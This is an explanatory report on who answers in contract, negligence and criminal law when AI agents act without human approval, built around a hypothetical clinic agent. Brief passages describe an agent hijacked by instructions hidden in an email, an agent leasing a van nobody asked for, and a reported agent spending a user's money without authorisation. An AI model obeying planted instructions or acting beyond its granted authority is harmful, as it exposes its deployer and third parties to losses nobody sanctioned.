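# Accountability when AI agents act without human approval

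## What human approval contributes to accountability

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps and takes actions with outside effects, such as sending messages, paying invoices or changing files. A chatbot that drafts an email is not an agent in this sense, but the same model becomes one if it has access to the mailbox and permission to send. Definitions vary. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's regulator for media and digital technology, defines agents by common features: they plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user has set.

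The developer, called the "provider" in the EU's AI Act and the "manufacturer" in EU product liability law, builds the model or the agent. The deployer is the organisation that uses the agent in its own operations, such as a bank or a hospital. Other firms are usually involved too. IMDA also counts the companies that supply platforms, tools and finished applications, and one company can have several of these roles.

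Accountability means having to explain an action and bear consequences for it, in law or within an organisation. It is easier to tell who should answer for a payment when a clerk makes it than when an agent makes it unsupervised. IMDA holds that deployers remain accountable for what their agents do, but concedes in the same document that continuous human oversight of every workflow becomes impractical at scale. Most of the difficulty lies in holding deployers accountable for actions that nobody was overseeing.

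### Gates, switches and later review

Human approval means that a person must accept a proposed action before the agent carries it out. CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent and one of IMDA's case studies, has a fairly typical arrangement. It can read files freely but needs an engineer's permission to edit them, and that permission expires when the session ends. It also needs permission to run a command, but one approval can last for the whole project. So a command that an engineer approved on Monday may run on Friday without anyone reviewing it, unless the monitoring software flags it as suspicious.

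Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, separate approval from monitoring by asking what happens if the person does nothing. An action that needs approval does not happen, while a monitored action goes ahead, though the person can stop or change it. They illustrate the difference with an older scale of automation. At level five the computer acts if a human approves, and at level six the human has a limited time to veto before the computer acts. On the scale this is one more increment of machine authority, but Baum and Laux consider it a difference in kind. For accountability they seem right, because an employee who has gone to lunch blocks a payment at level five but lets it through at level six.

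When review happens afterwards, a person reads the day's log or a weekly audit and corrects how the agent will behave in future, but the action under review has already taken effect. Baum and Laux base this distinction on whether the action has taken effect, not on how much time has passed. If payments wait in a batch until someone has looked through them, the reviewer can still stop each one, however long the wait. A person can also set limits in advance, such as a spending cap or a condition under which the agent must stop and ask. One employee may do all of these at once for different kinds of action.

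An organisation might stop requiring approval for every action because reviewing them all takes too much time. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, imagine the head of a research group whose agent handles dozens of emails an hour. If she reviews each reply properly, she loses the time she hoped to save. If she only looks at patterns afterwards, she may learn of a breach of confidence too late to prevent it. They conclude that she should set the agent's rules beforehand, inspect the results and revise the rules, with the agent referring certain cases back to her. Constant requests can also make approval less careful. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve.

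Baum and Laux are explicit that a mandatory sign-off counts as a gate however routine it has become, so a tired person's click still qualifies. Their distinction concerns causes, not the quality of oversight, which needs separate terms. Oversight is meaningful when the reviewer can understand and change the result, and sometimes does. It is nominal when the reviewer lacks the time, information, skill or authority to change anything.

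### What an approval step supplies

In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) complain that policymakers who want a human in an automated process rarely state what role the human should play. They list nine possible roles, several of which have little to do with answering for harm, such as slowing a system down or preserving human jobs. Four contributions matter for accountability.

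The plainest is a check on errors. Crootof and colleagues give the case of a system that estimates the risk of a medical treatment on the assumption that blood transfusions are available. For a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions the estimate is wrong, and a physician who knows the patient can see that. IMDA recommends placing approvals where such a catch is worth most: before high-stakes or irreversible actions, and before odd ones, such as a delivery route twice as long as the median. (How often reviewers catch anything is an empirical question, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that an overseer's presence does not make oversight reliable.)

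Approval also supplies authority. A purchase order with a manager's signature normally commits the company because the manager had the power to commit it, whether or not she read it carefully. Without the signature, the authority has to come from the general permission the deployer gave the agent beforehand. The limits of general permissions are unclear. "Keep the stockroom supplied" plainly covers a box of bandages, but it is unclear whether it covers three years' worth in one order.

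Human approval also provides a person whose conduct others can judge. Much of the law of fault depends on how someone's actions compare with what a careful person would have done, or on what they knew and intended. These tests can be applied to an approver, who is a named person and made a choice at a known moment with particular information on the screen. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) notes that when no such person stands out, it is hard to blame any one individual, because users, developers, deployers and third parties all lack complete control over an agent's behaviour. The law cannot blame the agent either, because it is not a legal person. But holding an approver responsible is fair only under certain conditions, which Crootof and colleagues list as the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. A physician who consults advisory software and keeps the decision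 can meet all of them.

Finally, an approval can leave a record of who accepted what, and when. *Right to History* (2026), a proposal for verifiable records of agents' actions, says that people who hand work to an agent need to know what happened, prove it to third parties, and verify that the agent stayed within its authority. An approval step does not guarantee any of this. LangGraph, a toolkit for building agents, can pause an agent until a person responds, but according to *Right to History* the pause produces no verifiable history. An agent with good logging can leave a detailed record without any human involvement, but that record shows only what the agent did, not whether anybody thought the action acceptable. The agent's own written reasoning is a poor substitute for that judgment, since IMDA cautions that such reasoning may not faithfully explain the action.

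A deployer that drops human approval can therefore replace much of what it contributed. Software can check for errors, limits set in advance can authorize actions, and logs can keep the record. The person who approved each action is harder to replace. Somebody wrote the limits, and Baum and colleagues want the person on whose behalf the agent acts to answer for the consequences, regardless of fault. But anyone judging that person must assess a decision, perhaps made weeks earlier, about a whole class of actions, which is harder than judging the approval of a single payment.

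### Four ways for accountability to fail

A liability gap is harm for which no person or company is legally answerable. Removing human approval can create one where liability requires human fault. Suppose an agent causes harm even though its developer built it with reasonable care and its deployer chose it and set it up with reasonable care. If someone had approved the action, that person might have been careless. Without an approver, it may be that no one was careless. Strict liability avoids this particular gap because it does not require proof of carelessness or intent.

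A proof gap exists when someone is legally liable for a harm but the victim cannot show who or why. It is easy to confuse with a liability gap, where no one is liable, because the victim gets no compensation in either case. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press handbook, distinguishes the moral versions of the two problems with the example of someone who steps in chewing gum. The person who dropped it deserves a reprimand but is long gone. The chapter's more serious example is the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that capsized outside Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had gone to sleep and left doors open, nobody had checked them, and the ship's design was also flawed. Many people were responsible, and it was difficult to work out how much responsibility each of them bore. An agent that combines one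 company's model, another's tools and a third's settings can create the same difficulty. A record of approval would give the victim one established fact to start from.

A recovery gap exists when someone is liable for harm but a contract, an insurance exclusion or a lack of assets prevents payment. *Humans Outside the Loop*, a law review article on liability for AI products, lists contractual limits on liability among the factors that distance the products' makers from the harm and make claimants less likely to recover anything. Human approval affects recovery indirectly. If an insurance policy covers losses from employees' mistakes but excludes losses from software acting alone, removing the employee turns a covered loss into an excluded one.

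Unlike these gaps, which hurt the victim, misplaced liability hurts a person who is held responsible for harm they could not realistically have prevented. It comes from keeping a powerless approver, not from removing approval. Nominal oversight removes the check on errors but leaves the approver's name on the record, which then becomes evidence against someone who had eight seconds and no way to say no. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) warns against this "scapegoating" because arrangements with a human in the loop often fail for reasons outside the human's control. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls such an operator a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that gives way in a crash to protect the driver, because the operator takes the blame and the technology's reputation is protected. Crootof and colleagues add that the arrangement also shields the people who designed, bought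 or deployed the system, some of whom may have been better placed to prevent the accident. That hurts future victims too, even if the present one is compensated.

### Whether anyone is responsible for a learning machine

The liability gap rests on an older philosophical claim that nobody is responsible, even morally, for what some machines do. Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) starts from the principle that people are responsible for an outcome only if they have control over it, meaning that they know the relevant facts and can freely choose among alternatives. With ordinary machines, the operating manual divides this control between manufacturer and operator. The manufacturer specifies what the machine will do, and an operator who uses it accordingly accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine departs from the specification, responsibility returns to the manufacturer.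 For example, someone who burns down the house with a candle is responsible for the fire, unless the candle exploded.

Learning machines disrupt this arrangement because they change their own behaviour in use. Matthias describes a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, and no operator commanded it. Nobody had enough control over the machine to take responsibility for what it did. Matthias calls the growing class of such cases the responsibility gap. Society can either stop using these machines, which Matthias thinks is unrealistic, or face the gap.

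Matthias dismisses human approval as a solution in a footnote, though it seems the obvious one. The example is a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no senior pathologist. An expert could verify each diagnosis and take responsibility for it, but the program exists precisely because no expert is available. Baum and colleagues make nearly the same argument about the email agent, except that the shortage is of staff time rather than pathologists.

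The argument's weak point is its premise that people are responsible only for what they control at the moment of harm. The handbook chapter *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* gives the counterexample of a driver with epilepsy who knows the danger but drives anyway, has a seizure and injures a cyclist. The driver has no control at the moment of the crash but is still responsible for having knowingly taken the risk. By the same reasoning, whoever deploys a machine with foreseeable failures is responsible for those failures. The chapter allows that a gap in responsibility may remain where the harm was unforeseeable.

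Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that AI produces an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap. The central example is Bernard Williams's lorry driver, who runs over a child through no fault of his own and could not have foreseen it. He would still wrong the parents if he said it had nothing to do with him, because they have a right to ask him for an answer. For Kiener, people are answerable for a harm if they caused it and had a duty to guard against harm of that kind. Many of the people who build, test and use an AI system will meet both conditions, so the practical difficulty is having too many answerable people.

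Kiener's driver owes an explanation, but a person who took due care can still escape blame and legal redress by showing that they did. Accountability involves both explaining and bearing consequences, and the argument establishes only a duty to explain. A patient harmed by an agent could receive sincere explanations but no compensation. Legislators and courts decide whether somebody must pay, and they can assign liability without first deciding how much control moral responsibility requires.

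### A clinic without approvals

Imagine a private clinic that buys an agent from a software company and connects it to the clinic's ordering system, bank account and prescription records. The managers instruct the agent to keep the stockroom supplied, pay suppliers' invoices and renew repeat prescriptions. No employee approves any of these actions before they take effect. In a single month the agent does the following:

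(a) It orders 5,000 boxes of surgical gloves from the clinic's usual supplier, when the clinic needs 500. The supplier accepts the order and ships the gloves.

(b) It pays a genuine invoice from another supplier into the wrong bank account. The money has left the clinic, and the supplier has not received it.

(c) It renews a prescription for a patient who has recently started a second medicine that makes the first one unsafe. The patient's file lists the second medicine. A pharmacy dispenses the prescription, and the patient takes it and falls seriously ill.

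Nobody at the clinic knows about any of this until afterwards.

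## When an agent's act counts as the deployer's own

The supplier that shipped 5,000 boxes of gloves expects the clinic to pay for them. The clinic's managers reply that nobody there ordered the gloves. A court would first have to decide whose act the order was, a question lawyers call attribution. Attribution is narrower than liability, because the clinic could still have a defence even if the order counts as its own. But if the order was not the clinic's act, the supplier has no contract to enforce.

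### A clerk's order and a program's order

Suppose a purchasing clerk had sent the order. A company can act only through people, and agency law sets out when a person's act counts as the company's. In agency law, an "agent" is a person who acts for someone else, the principal. The clerk has actual authority to do whatever she can reasonably take the principal's instructions to cover. An instruction to keep the stockroom supplied gives her actual authority to buy gloves, though probably not ten times as many as the clinic needs.

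The supplier cannot see what the managers told the clerk, so agency law also recognises apparent authority, which depends on what the principal has led an outsider to believe. If the clinic put the clerk in charge of ordering and has paid for her orders for years, the supplier may reasonably assume that she is authorised to place this one. The clinic then has to pay, even if a manager privately forbade her to buy more than 600 boxes.

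Vicarious liability, an employer's liability for what its employees do, mostly concerns injuries rather than contracts. If the clerk carelessly hurts someone in the course of her work, the clinic must pay, even if it chose, trained and supervised her well. An employer is liable only if the employee did something wrong and did it as part of the job rather than on some errand of her own.

These rules do not fit software, because they all assume that the actor is a person. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of American agency law by the American Law Institute that US courts often follow, a computer program cannot be a principal or an agent. It is an instrument of whoever uses it. If it malfunctions, the legal consequences are the same as for any other instrument, even if neither its designer nor its user anticipated the malfunction.

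In law, then, the clinic's ordering agent is more like a fax machine than like the clerk, and this deprives the clinic of a defence. If a clerk exceeds her authority and the supplier knows it, the clinic does not have to honour the deal. The software has no authority to exceed, so the clinic needs a different argument to escape the order.

### Contracts that no human reviewed

A contract traditionally needs an agreement, and it is not obvious who agrees when two programs exchange an order and an acceptance overnight. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, a model statute that nearly every US state has adopted, addresses this problem. Section 14, which appears in Minnesota's version as *Automated Transactions* (Minnesota Revisor of Statutes), allows the "electronic agents" of two parties to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions or the resulting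 terms. A person can also contract with a program by doing something that she is free to refuse and has reason to know will complete the deal. Ordinary contract law determines the terms.

The act's drafters saw an electronic agent as a tool with preset programming, whose user is generally responsible for the results. They foresaw programs that would learn from experience and rewrite their own instructions, and they left it to the courts to adapt the definition if such programs arrived. Section 14 therefore answers the objection that no human reviewed what the program did, but it doesn't address what happens when the program does something its user never wanted.

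The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024 and later published it with a detailed guide (UNCITRAL, 2025). A model law is a template with no legal force until a country enacts it. This one covers any computer system that can act without a person's review, including systems that may give different outputs for the same input. Under Article 5, a contract is not invalid merely because no person reviewed the steps that formed it.

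Under Article 7, if the parties have agreed on a procedure for deciding whose action something is, that procedure governs. Otherwise, the action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose. An unexpected outcome is not enough on its own to avoid attribution. Under UNCITRAL's approach, a court identifies the user by looking for the person with the strongest link to the action, considering factors such as who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The user does not have to know about the individual operation.

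This matters for the clinic because it rents its agent from a software company, which may well run the agent on its own computers. The clinic is still the user because it set the task and the gloves were for its stockroom. It may have a separate claim against the software company, depending partly on their contract, but that claim doesn't involve the supplier.

UNCITRAL worded its model law to avoid suggesting that a system is a party with a will of its own. The law does not call systems "autonomous", and Article 5 avoids the word "decision". Under Article 10, unless another law provides otherwise, using an automated system does not by itself excuse a failure to comply with the law, including a failure to perform a contract. As between the clinic and its supplier, the clinic therefore still owes the misdirected payment, because the supplier did not receive it.

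Human approval makes almost no difference to whether an agent's act counts as the deployer's own. In contract law, the order for 5,000 boxes is the clinic's whether or not a manager glanced at it and clicked "approve", so removing her does not create a liability gap. Having her look is still worthwhile because she might notice the extra zero.

### Blaming the software in court

Companies have occasionally argued that a program's statements are not theirs. The best-known example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. Jake Moffatt needed to fly after a grandmother's death and asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that a customer could buy a ticket and claim the reduced fare within 90 days. But the airline did not give the discount after travel, as stated on another page of its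 website, and it refused the refund.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it a remarkable submission. It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. The correct rule was on another page, but this did not excuse the airline, because a customer had no reason to trust one part of the site over another. The tribunal awarded the customer, Moffatt, about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

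*Moffatt* is a more limited decision than people often suggest when they cite it as proof that companies are liable for whatever their AI does. It binds no other court, and it concerned a chatbot that gave information, not an agent that took actions. Moffatt won on the ground of negligent misrepresentation. The tribunal attributed the chatbot's statement to Air Canada, then separately found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. If Air Canada had shown that it tested and monitored the chatbot carefully, the statement would still have been its own, but Moffatt might have lost.

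The regional court in Kiel, Germany, rejected a similar defence the same month. A business information service had published a notice, generated automatically from register data, falsely stating that a company faced deletion for lack of assets. The service pointed out that no human had been involved, but the court held it responsible because it had chosen to use the software.

Regulators have been more sweeping than the courts. In *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (March 2026), its guidance for businesses that deal with consumers, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) tells firms that they are responsible for what an AI agent does in the same way as for what an employee does. This holds even if another company designed or supplies the agent, and whether or not anyone checks its decisions. A firm that breaks consumer law risks a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide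 turnover. The CMA also wants a person to actively check the agent's decisions, though its worked examples describe regular review by someone with suitable experience, not approval of every refund.

On 30 October 2026, the CMA and Britain's financial, data protection and communications regulators, working together as the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), published *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy*, a joint statement on how existing law applies to personal AI agents. According to the law firm Ashurst, the forum's view is that autonomy does not reduce legal accountability. Ashurst also notes the forum's concern about "many hands", the gap in proof that arises when several companies share in supplying and running one agent.

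The head of America's consumer protection agency has taken a similar position. According to Zweifel-Keegan's October 2026 column *A view from DC*, Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson described agents as tools at a Reuters event on 25 September. He objected to language that makes them sound like people, which he regards as a way for companies to avoid liability for outcomes they caused. He also stressed the importance of audit trails. Zweifel-Keegan infers from these remarks a "de facto federal standard" under which companies must keep unalterable logs of who authorised each task and within what limits. Conference remarks are weak support for such a standard because they create no legal duty, although the logs would be useful to a company under investigation.

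### A software vendor as the employer's agent

In the cases above, the deployer tried to avoid responsibility for its software. *Mobley v. Workday*, a case in a federal court in California, raises the possibility that the company supplying the software may itself be the deployer's agent in the traditional legal sense. Workday sells software that employers use to screen job applicants. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's system and every employer turned him down. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied. He sued Workday, not the employers, for discrimination.

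Workday replied that it was not Mobley's prospective employer and only supplied tools. But the federal discrimination statutes define an employer to include its agents, and in July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed the case to proceed on that basis. Mobley alleged that employers had handed Workday a traditional part of hiring, rejecting some candidates and advancing others, and that its software did more than apply the employers' criteria by rote. Judge Lin added that distinguishing between human and software decision-makers could gut the discrimination laws.

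The ruling is compatible with the *Restatement* because companies can be agents, and it applies to Workday as a company without making its software an agent. It adds a defendant without releasing the employers. This can help a rejected applicant a great deal, because she might otherwise have to sue a hundred employers over the same program. In May 2025 Judge Lin allowed the age discrimination claim to go forward as a nationwide collective action for applicants aged 40 and over. These rulings settled who could be sued and on whose behalf, but did not decide whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

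The reasoning is hard to apply to the clinic because it depends on statutes that mention agents, and no comparable statute covers orders for gloves. But if a software company sells an agent that decides which patients get appointments, a court could reach the same result under a discrimination law with similar wording.

### Mistakes the other side should have noticed

The clinic's best defence to the supplier's bill is that the supplier must have realised something was wrong. Contract law has long barred a party from accepting an offer that it knows the other made by mistake. When software places the order, and perhaps other software accepts it, a court has to decide whose knowledge counts.

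*Quoine v. B2C2*, which Singapore's highest court decided in 2020, is the leading case. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with a program that worked without human involvement. In April 2017 a fault on Quoine's side cut the exchange off from outside market prices, and it ran short of ordinary orders. B2C2's program had a fallback price for such conditions, 10 bitcoin for one ether, when the market rate was about 0.04. The exchange's software flagged two customers as short of funds and began closing their positions by buying ether at the best price available, which was B2C2's, some 250 times the market rate. Quoine noticed the next day and reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued.

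Quoine argued that the trades were void because the customers would never knowingly have paid such a price, and B2C2 must have known it. The majority disagreed. Because the programs were deterministic, doing exactly what their code prescribed, and had no knowledge of their own, the majority looked at what B2C2's programmer had known and intended from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. He had chosen the fallback price to protect B2C2 in unusual conditions, not to exploit another trader's mistake. The majority also thought the customers were mistaken about how the exchange would operate, rather than about the terms of the trades. B2C2 won its claim for breach of contract. Jonathan Mance, who dissented, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and would have let the reversal stand.

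The majority's test is workable where a programmer has typed in the number 10, but it suits the clinic's agent badly because nobody typed in the figure 5,000. The agent generated it from a model that one company trained, the clinic's instruction and that day's stock records. The test also makes it safer for a supplier not to have staff read orders. A salesperson who read the clinic's order might well have realised that it was a mistake, and the supplier could not then have held the clinic to it. If software accepted the order without anyone reading it, the only person whose knowledge counts is a programmer who has never heard of the clinic.

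UNCITRAL considered a general rule for determining a party's state of mind when an automated system acts for it, but left the matter to judges. It did write a rule on unexpected actions, Article 8, which countries can adopt or omit. By default, whoever uses an automated system in trade bears the risk of its output. Under Article 8, however, the other party cannot rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or ought to have known, that the user did not expect it. The words "ought to have known" cover a party that avoids finding out, since a court can ask what a reasonable party in its position would have realised.

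Under Article 8, the clinic has a decent argument about the supplier's knowledge. Its usual supplier has a history of its orders, and if those have been for around 500 boxes, an order for 5,000 looks like a mistake, though less so during an epidemic. The condition about the clinic's own expectations is harder to meet. UNCITRAL treats information about a system's design and operation as relevant to what its user could have expected. If the software company's manual warns that the agent sometimes gets quantities wrong, the supplier can reply that the clinic should have expected a wrong quantity. This condition becomes harder to meet as people learn more about the errors AI agents make.

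In a country that has not adopted Article 8, the clinic must rely on the ordinary law of mistake and faces the same difficulties as in *Quoine*. It will most likely have to pay for the gloves or negotiate a return.

The clinic could have protected itself by agreeing with the supplier beforehand that any order above 1,000 boxes needs a manager's confirmation. The supplier could then hardly have relied on an unconfirmed order for 5,000. A spending cap that exists only in the clinic's own settings gives much less protection, because the supplier does not know about it. In *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, Teresa Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) are drafting standard terms on automated contracting between businesses for the European Law Institute, in collaboration with UNCITRAL.

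### Acts outside any instruction

An agent that orders too many gloves is still doing what the managers asked, though badly. An agent might also do something nobody asked for, such as leasing a delivery van because deliveries have been late. A clerk who did this would probably have neither actual nor apparent authority, since people in charge of stockrooms do not normally lease vans, and the leasing company would have no contract with the clinic.

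For software the answer is less clear. Article 7 attributes an action to the person who uses the system "for that purpose", and the clinic could object that it used the agent to buy supplies, not to lease vehicles. The wording gives this objection some support. But a court applying the article looks for the person with the strongest link to the action, and nobody has a stronger link to this lease than the clinic. An unexpected outcome does not defeat attribution by itself either. The clinic would probably have to rely on Article 8 and argue that the leasing company should have been suspicious.

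Samir Chopra and Laurence White, in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011), propose giving software something like authority. The deployer would define what its agent may do, and outsiders could hold the deployer to acts that appeared to fall within those limits, but not to acts that plainly fell outside them. Outsiders would then have a reason to check what an agent may do before dealing with it, which is more useful than asking what a programmer had in mind years earlier. The proposal requires some way for outsiders to see those limits, and law that treats software as the deployer's instrument gives deployers little reason to publish them.

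An outsider may also hijack the agent, for instance by hiding instructions in an email it reads. UNCITRAL extends Article 8 to outputs affected by third-party interference, so the action still counts as the clinic's by default. The clinic can disown it only against someone who knew or should have known, such as a supplier that planted the instructions itself. If an innocent supplier received a plausible order, the clinic bears the loss unless it can recover from the hijacker.

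Consumers are starting to face the same risk. The rules on attribution protect outsiders who deal with a company's software, but someone with a personal AI agent is the user, so its purchases count as hers. When Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in Britain on 24 November 2026, the CMA (2026) stressed that the usual consumer rules apply to such products, so providers must give users clear information and fair terms. Eight days earlier, in a letter to ministers, the four British regulators had set out their expectations of firms bringing personal agents to market (DRCF 2026). In the United States, CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* reports that Senator Mark Warner wants to require agents to operate like fiduciaries, who must put their client's interests first. Agency law already requires that loyalty of human agents, but because tools owe their users nothing,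 the comparison with instruments leaves this duty out.

### Treating software like an employee

The clerk and the program differ most when someone gets hurt. Suppose a human employee at the clinic had renewed the dangerous prescription without looking at the patient's file. Because she was careless at work, the clinic would have to compensate the patient even if its managers had done everything right. If the agent made the same mistake, there would be no careless employee for the clinic to answer for, so the clinic would be harder to sue, which can leave a liability gap.

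Some scholars want to prevent this by extending vicarious liability to software. Anat Lior, in *AI Entities as AI Agents* (2020), proposes treating AI like an employee, so that the person or company it acts for is strictly liable for the harm it causes. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024), argue that replacing a person with a program should not reduce the care a company owes the public. Courts would judge the program's behaviour by an objective standard, regardless of intent. The CMA's comparison with employees has much the same effect in British consumer law.

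Lior's analogy is incomplete because employers are strictly liable only for their employees' wrongs, and a court still needs a way to decide when software has done wrong. The prescription case is easy because a competent employee would have read the file, which listed the second medicine, and the agent did not act on that listing. A wrong is harder to identify when the agent does something no employee could do, or when it makes fewer mistakes than people but different ones.

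It is also unclear who the employer would be. The clinic chose the agent's tasks, but the developer trained the model and may be able to change its behaviour overnight. SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) mentions a proposal from a group at Harvard to sort AI agents as medieval English law sorted dogs, foxes and wolves, with liability falling on whoever actually controls the agent. This is fair to the companies, but the patient might have to find out who controlled what before she could claim anything. Always holding the deployer liable first is cruder but would help her more, since she knows which clinic she went to. The clinic could then claim against the developer, if their contract allows it.

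Courts have not generally adopted such a rule. The prescription renewal counts as the clinic's act, but Article 7 of the model law expressly leaves the consequences of attribution to other law, as does most of the law described here. Unless some form of strict liability applies, the patient still has to find a person or company that was careless.

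## Negligence and criminal law when nobody chose the act

The patient who took the unsafe prescription will probably sue the clinic for negligence, the general law of carelessness. She has to prove that the clinic owed her a duty of care, that it breached the duty by taking less care than a reasonable clinic would, that the breach caused her illness, and that courts compensate this kind of harm. Duty and harm are easy to show, because a clinic owes its patients reasonable care and she was seriously ill.

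Breach is much harder to prove. If a doctor had approved the renewal, her lawyer could ask what was on his screen, how long he looked at it, and whether a competent doctor would have noticed the second medicine. Nobody approved it, so the lawyer has to ask whether it was careless to run the agent with these permissions and controls. Perhaps the clinic should not have let it renew prescriptions at all, or should have made it refer cases to a doctor when a patient's medicines had changed.

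Herbosch (2025) describes the same shift in *Liability for AI Agents*. A court can ask whether people were right to rely on a particular output if they check outputs individually, but if they can't or don't, it has to examine the decision to use the agent and keep using it. A clinic that changed nothing after its agent had two near misses in March is therefore in a worse legal position in April than one that had no warning.

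### How much supervision is enough

American courts often approach this question with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Failing to take a precaution is careless if its burden, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

B < P × L

In that case, a barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank when its attendant had been away for 21 hours. Judge Learned Hand held that the barge should have had someone aboard during working hours, but declined to make a general rule about unattended barges.

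Suppose the clinic's agent renews 2,000 prescriptions a month, and a pharmacist paid $60 an hour needs three minutes to check each one, so checking them all costs $6,000 a month. If unchecked renewals seriously injure one patient a year, at a cost of $200,000, the expected loss is almost $17,000 a month, and a clinic that checks nothing is careless. But if software can pick out the 100 renewals where the patient's medicines have changed, and these include nearly all the dangerous ones, checking only those costs $300. Checking the other 1,900 would cost another $5,700 and prevent very few injuries, so a clinic that skips them has a good defence. Real clinics seldom know the probability of injury this precisely, which is a large part of the patient's difficulty in proving negligence.

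Herbosch applies the same test to agents, and accepts that the burden of closer supervision can outweigh its benefits. The article suggests relaxing the standard slightly for people who oversee repetitive tasks, because humans are bad at sustained attention. In some fields it may become negligent not to use AI, if a well-supervised system does better than people alone.

The developer also has a duty to build reliable software and to tell deployers how to use it safely. A developer that knows its agent sometimes misreads patient files should warn the clinic, and may need to build in a human check where errors could injure someone. A clear warning also makes it harder for the clinic to excuse itself. However, Herbosch points out that excessive warnings lead people to ignore the important ones.

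### Unpredictable errors and foreseeable harm

A defendant in a negligence case is liable only for harm that a reasonable person could have foreseen. The clinic might argue that nobody could have predicted this renewal, since the agent had handled hundreds of similar ones correctly and even its developer cannot explain the mistake. If courts accepted that argument, nobody would be liable for many of the errors agents make.

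According to Herbosch, courts should not accept the defense that an agent's error was unpredictable, because only the category of harm has to be foreseeable. Anyone who deploys a prescribing agent knows that it will get some prescriptions wrong and that a wrong prescription can make a patient ill, even though nobody knows which ones will be wrong. The unpredictability of the particular error therefore does not break the chain of causation between the decision to deploy the agent and the illness. Courts have also long dealt with uncertainty about causes in malpractice cases where it was unclear whether a different treatment would have helped.

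Herbosch is arguing against scholars such as Andrew Selbst, who doubts in *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (2020) that negligence suits people who rely on systems they cannot understand. A user who can't tell a good output from a bad one may have no way of knowing when more care is needed. The victim has the same problem in court, because she must say what a reasonable clinic would have done differently. Most people know roughly how a careful driver behaves, but far fewer know what tests, limits and alarms a careful clinic gives a prescription agent. Customs only a year or two old offer little guidance.

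Herbosch concedes much of this objection. No single measure shows whether a system is accurate enough, organisations often have no record of how well their human staff performed, and an agent can do worse than people or rival products without anyone having been negligent. Showing that the agent made a mistake therefore does little to prove negligence. The patient also needs an expert to say which controls a reasonable clinic would have used, and records of the ones this clinic used.

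Herbosch seems right about foreseeability, but the sceptics are right that breach is hard to prove. The patient's problem is mostly proving that the clinic or the developer was careless. The law itself leaves the patient without a negligence claim only if neither was.

The foreseeability argument also has a limit that matters more now than in 2025. Herbosch assumed that agents perform specific tasks with easily identified risks, and accepted that more autonomous systems might cause a kind of harm nobody could foresee. An agent with broad access to a company's systems is more likely to fail in unexpected ways.

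### The payment to the wrong account

Negligence law is much less useful for the misdirected payment. The supplier doesn't need it, because the clinic still owes the price under their contract. The clinic has lost the money and can demand repayment from whoever received it, but if that person has emptied the account and vanished, the clinic will want to sue the software company.

The obstacle is that American law imposes no general duty to avoid causing purely financial loss, as Herbosch notes, citing the American Law Institute's *Restatement*. The patient avoids this problem because she suffered a physical injury, but the clinic will probably have to rely on its contract with the software company.

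Even if the company owed a duty, the clinic would still have to explain its own conduct. It connected the agent to its bank account and let it pay unfamiliar accounts without confirmation. Calling a supplier when its bank details change takes a few minutes and is rarely necessary, so the burden of precaution (B) is tiny compared with the risk of losing a whole invoice. Herbosch adds that a deployer that assumed the risk cannot shift the loss to the developer.

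The clinic also cannot plausibly say that nobody expected this kind of error. *AI Liability Report The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025), from the American advocacy group ARI, mentions that OpenAI's Operator agent had reportedly spent a user's money without authorisation, and warns that the same failure of safeguards might have allowed much larger losses. Payment errors were already a known type of harm when the clinic deployed its agent. The clinic will probably have to absorb the loss, which seems fair, since it saved money by skipping a check that would likely have prevented it.

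### Crimes that require intent

Criminal law leaves a wider gap because fraud, theft and hacking generally require knowledge or intent. Some other crimes require only serious carelessness. If the patient had died, English prosecutors could have considered a charge of gross negligence manslaughter against whoever set up the prescription system, without showing that anyone meant to hurt her.

Human approval matters more in criminal law than in contract law. A manager who approves an insurance claim knowing it is false commits fraud. If an AI agent writes and submits the claim without the managers' knowledge, there may be no guilty person. Prosecuting the company does not generally solve the problem, because American courts convict a company only for a crime that one of its employees or other representatives committed.

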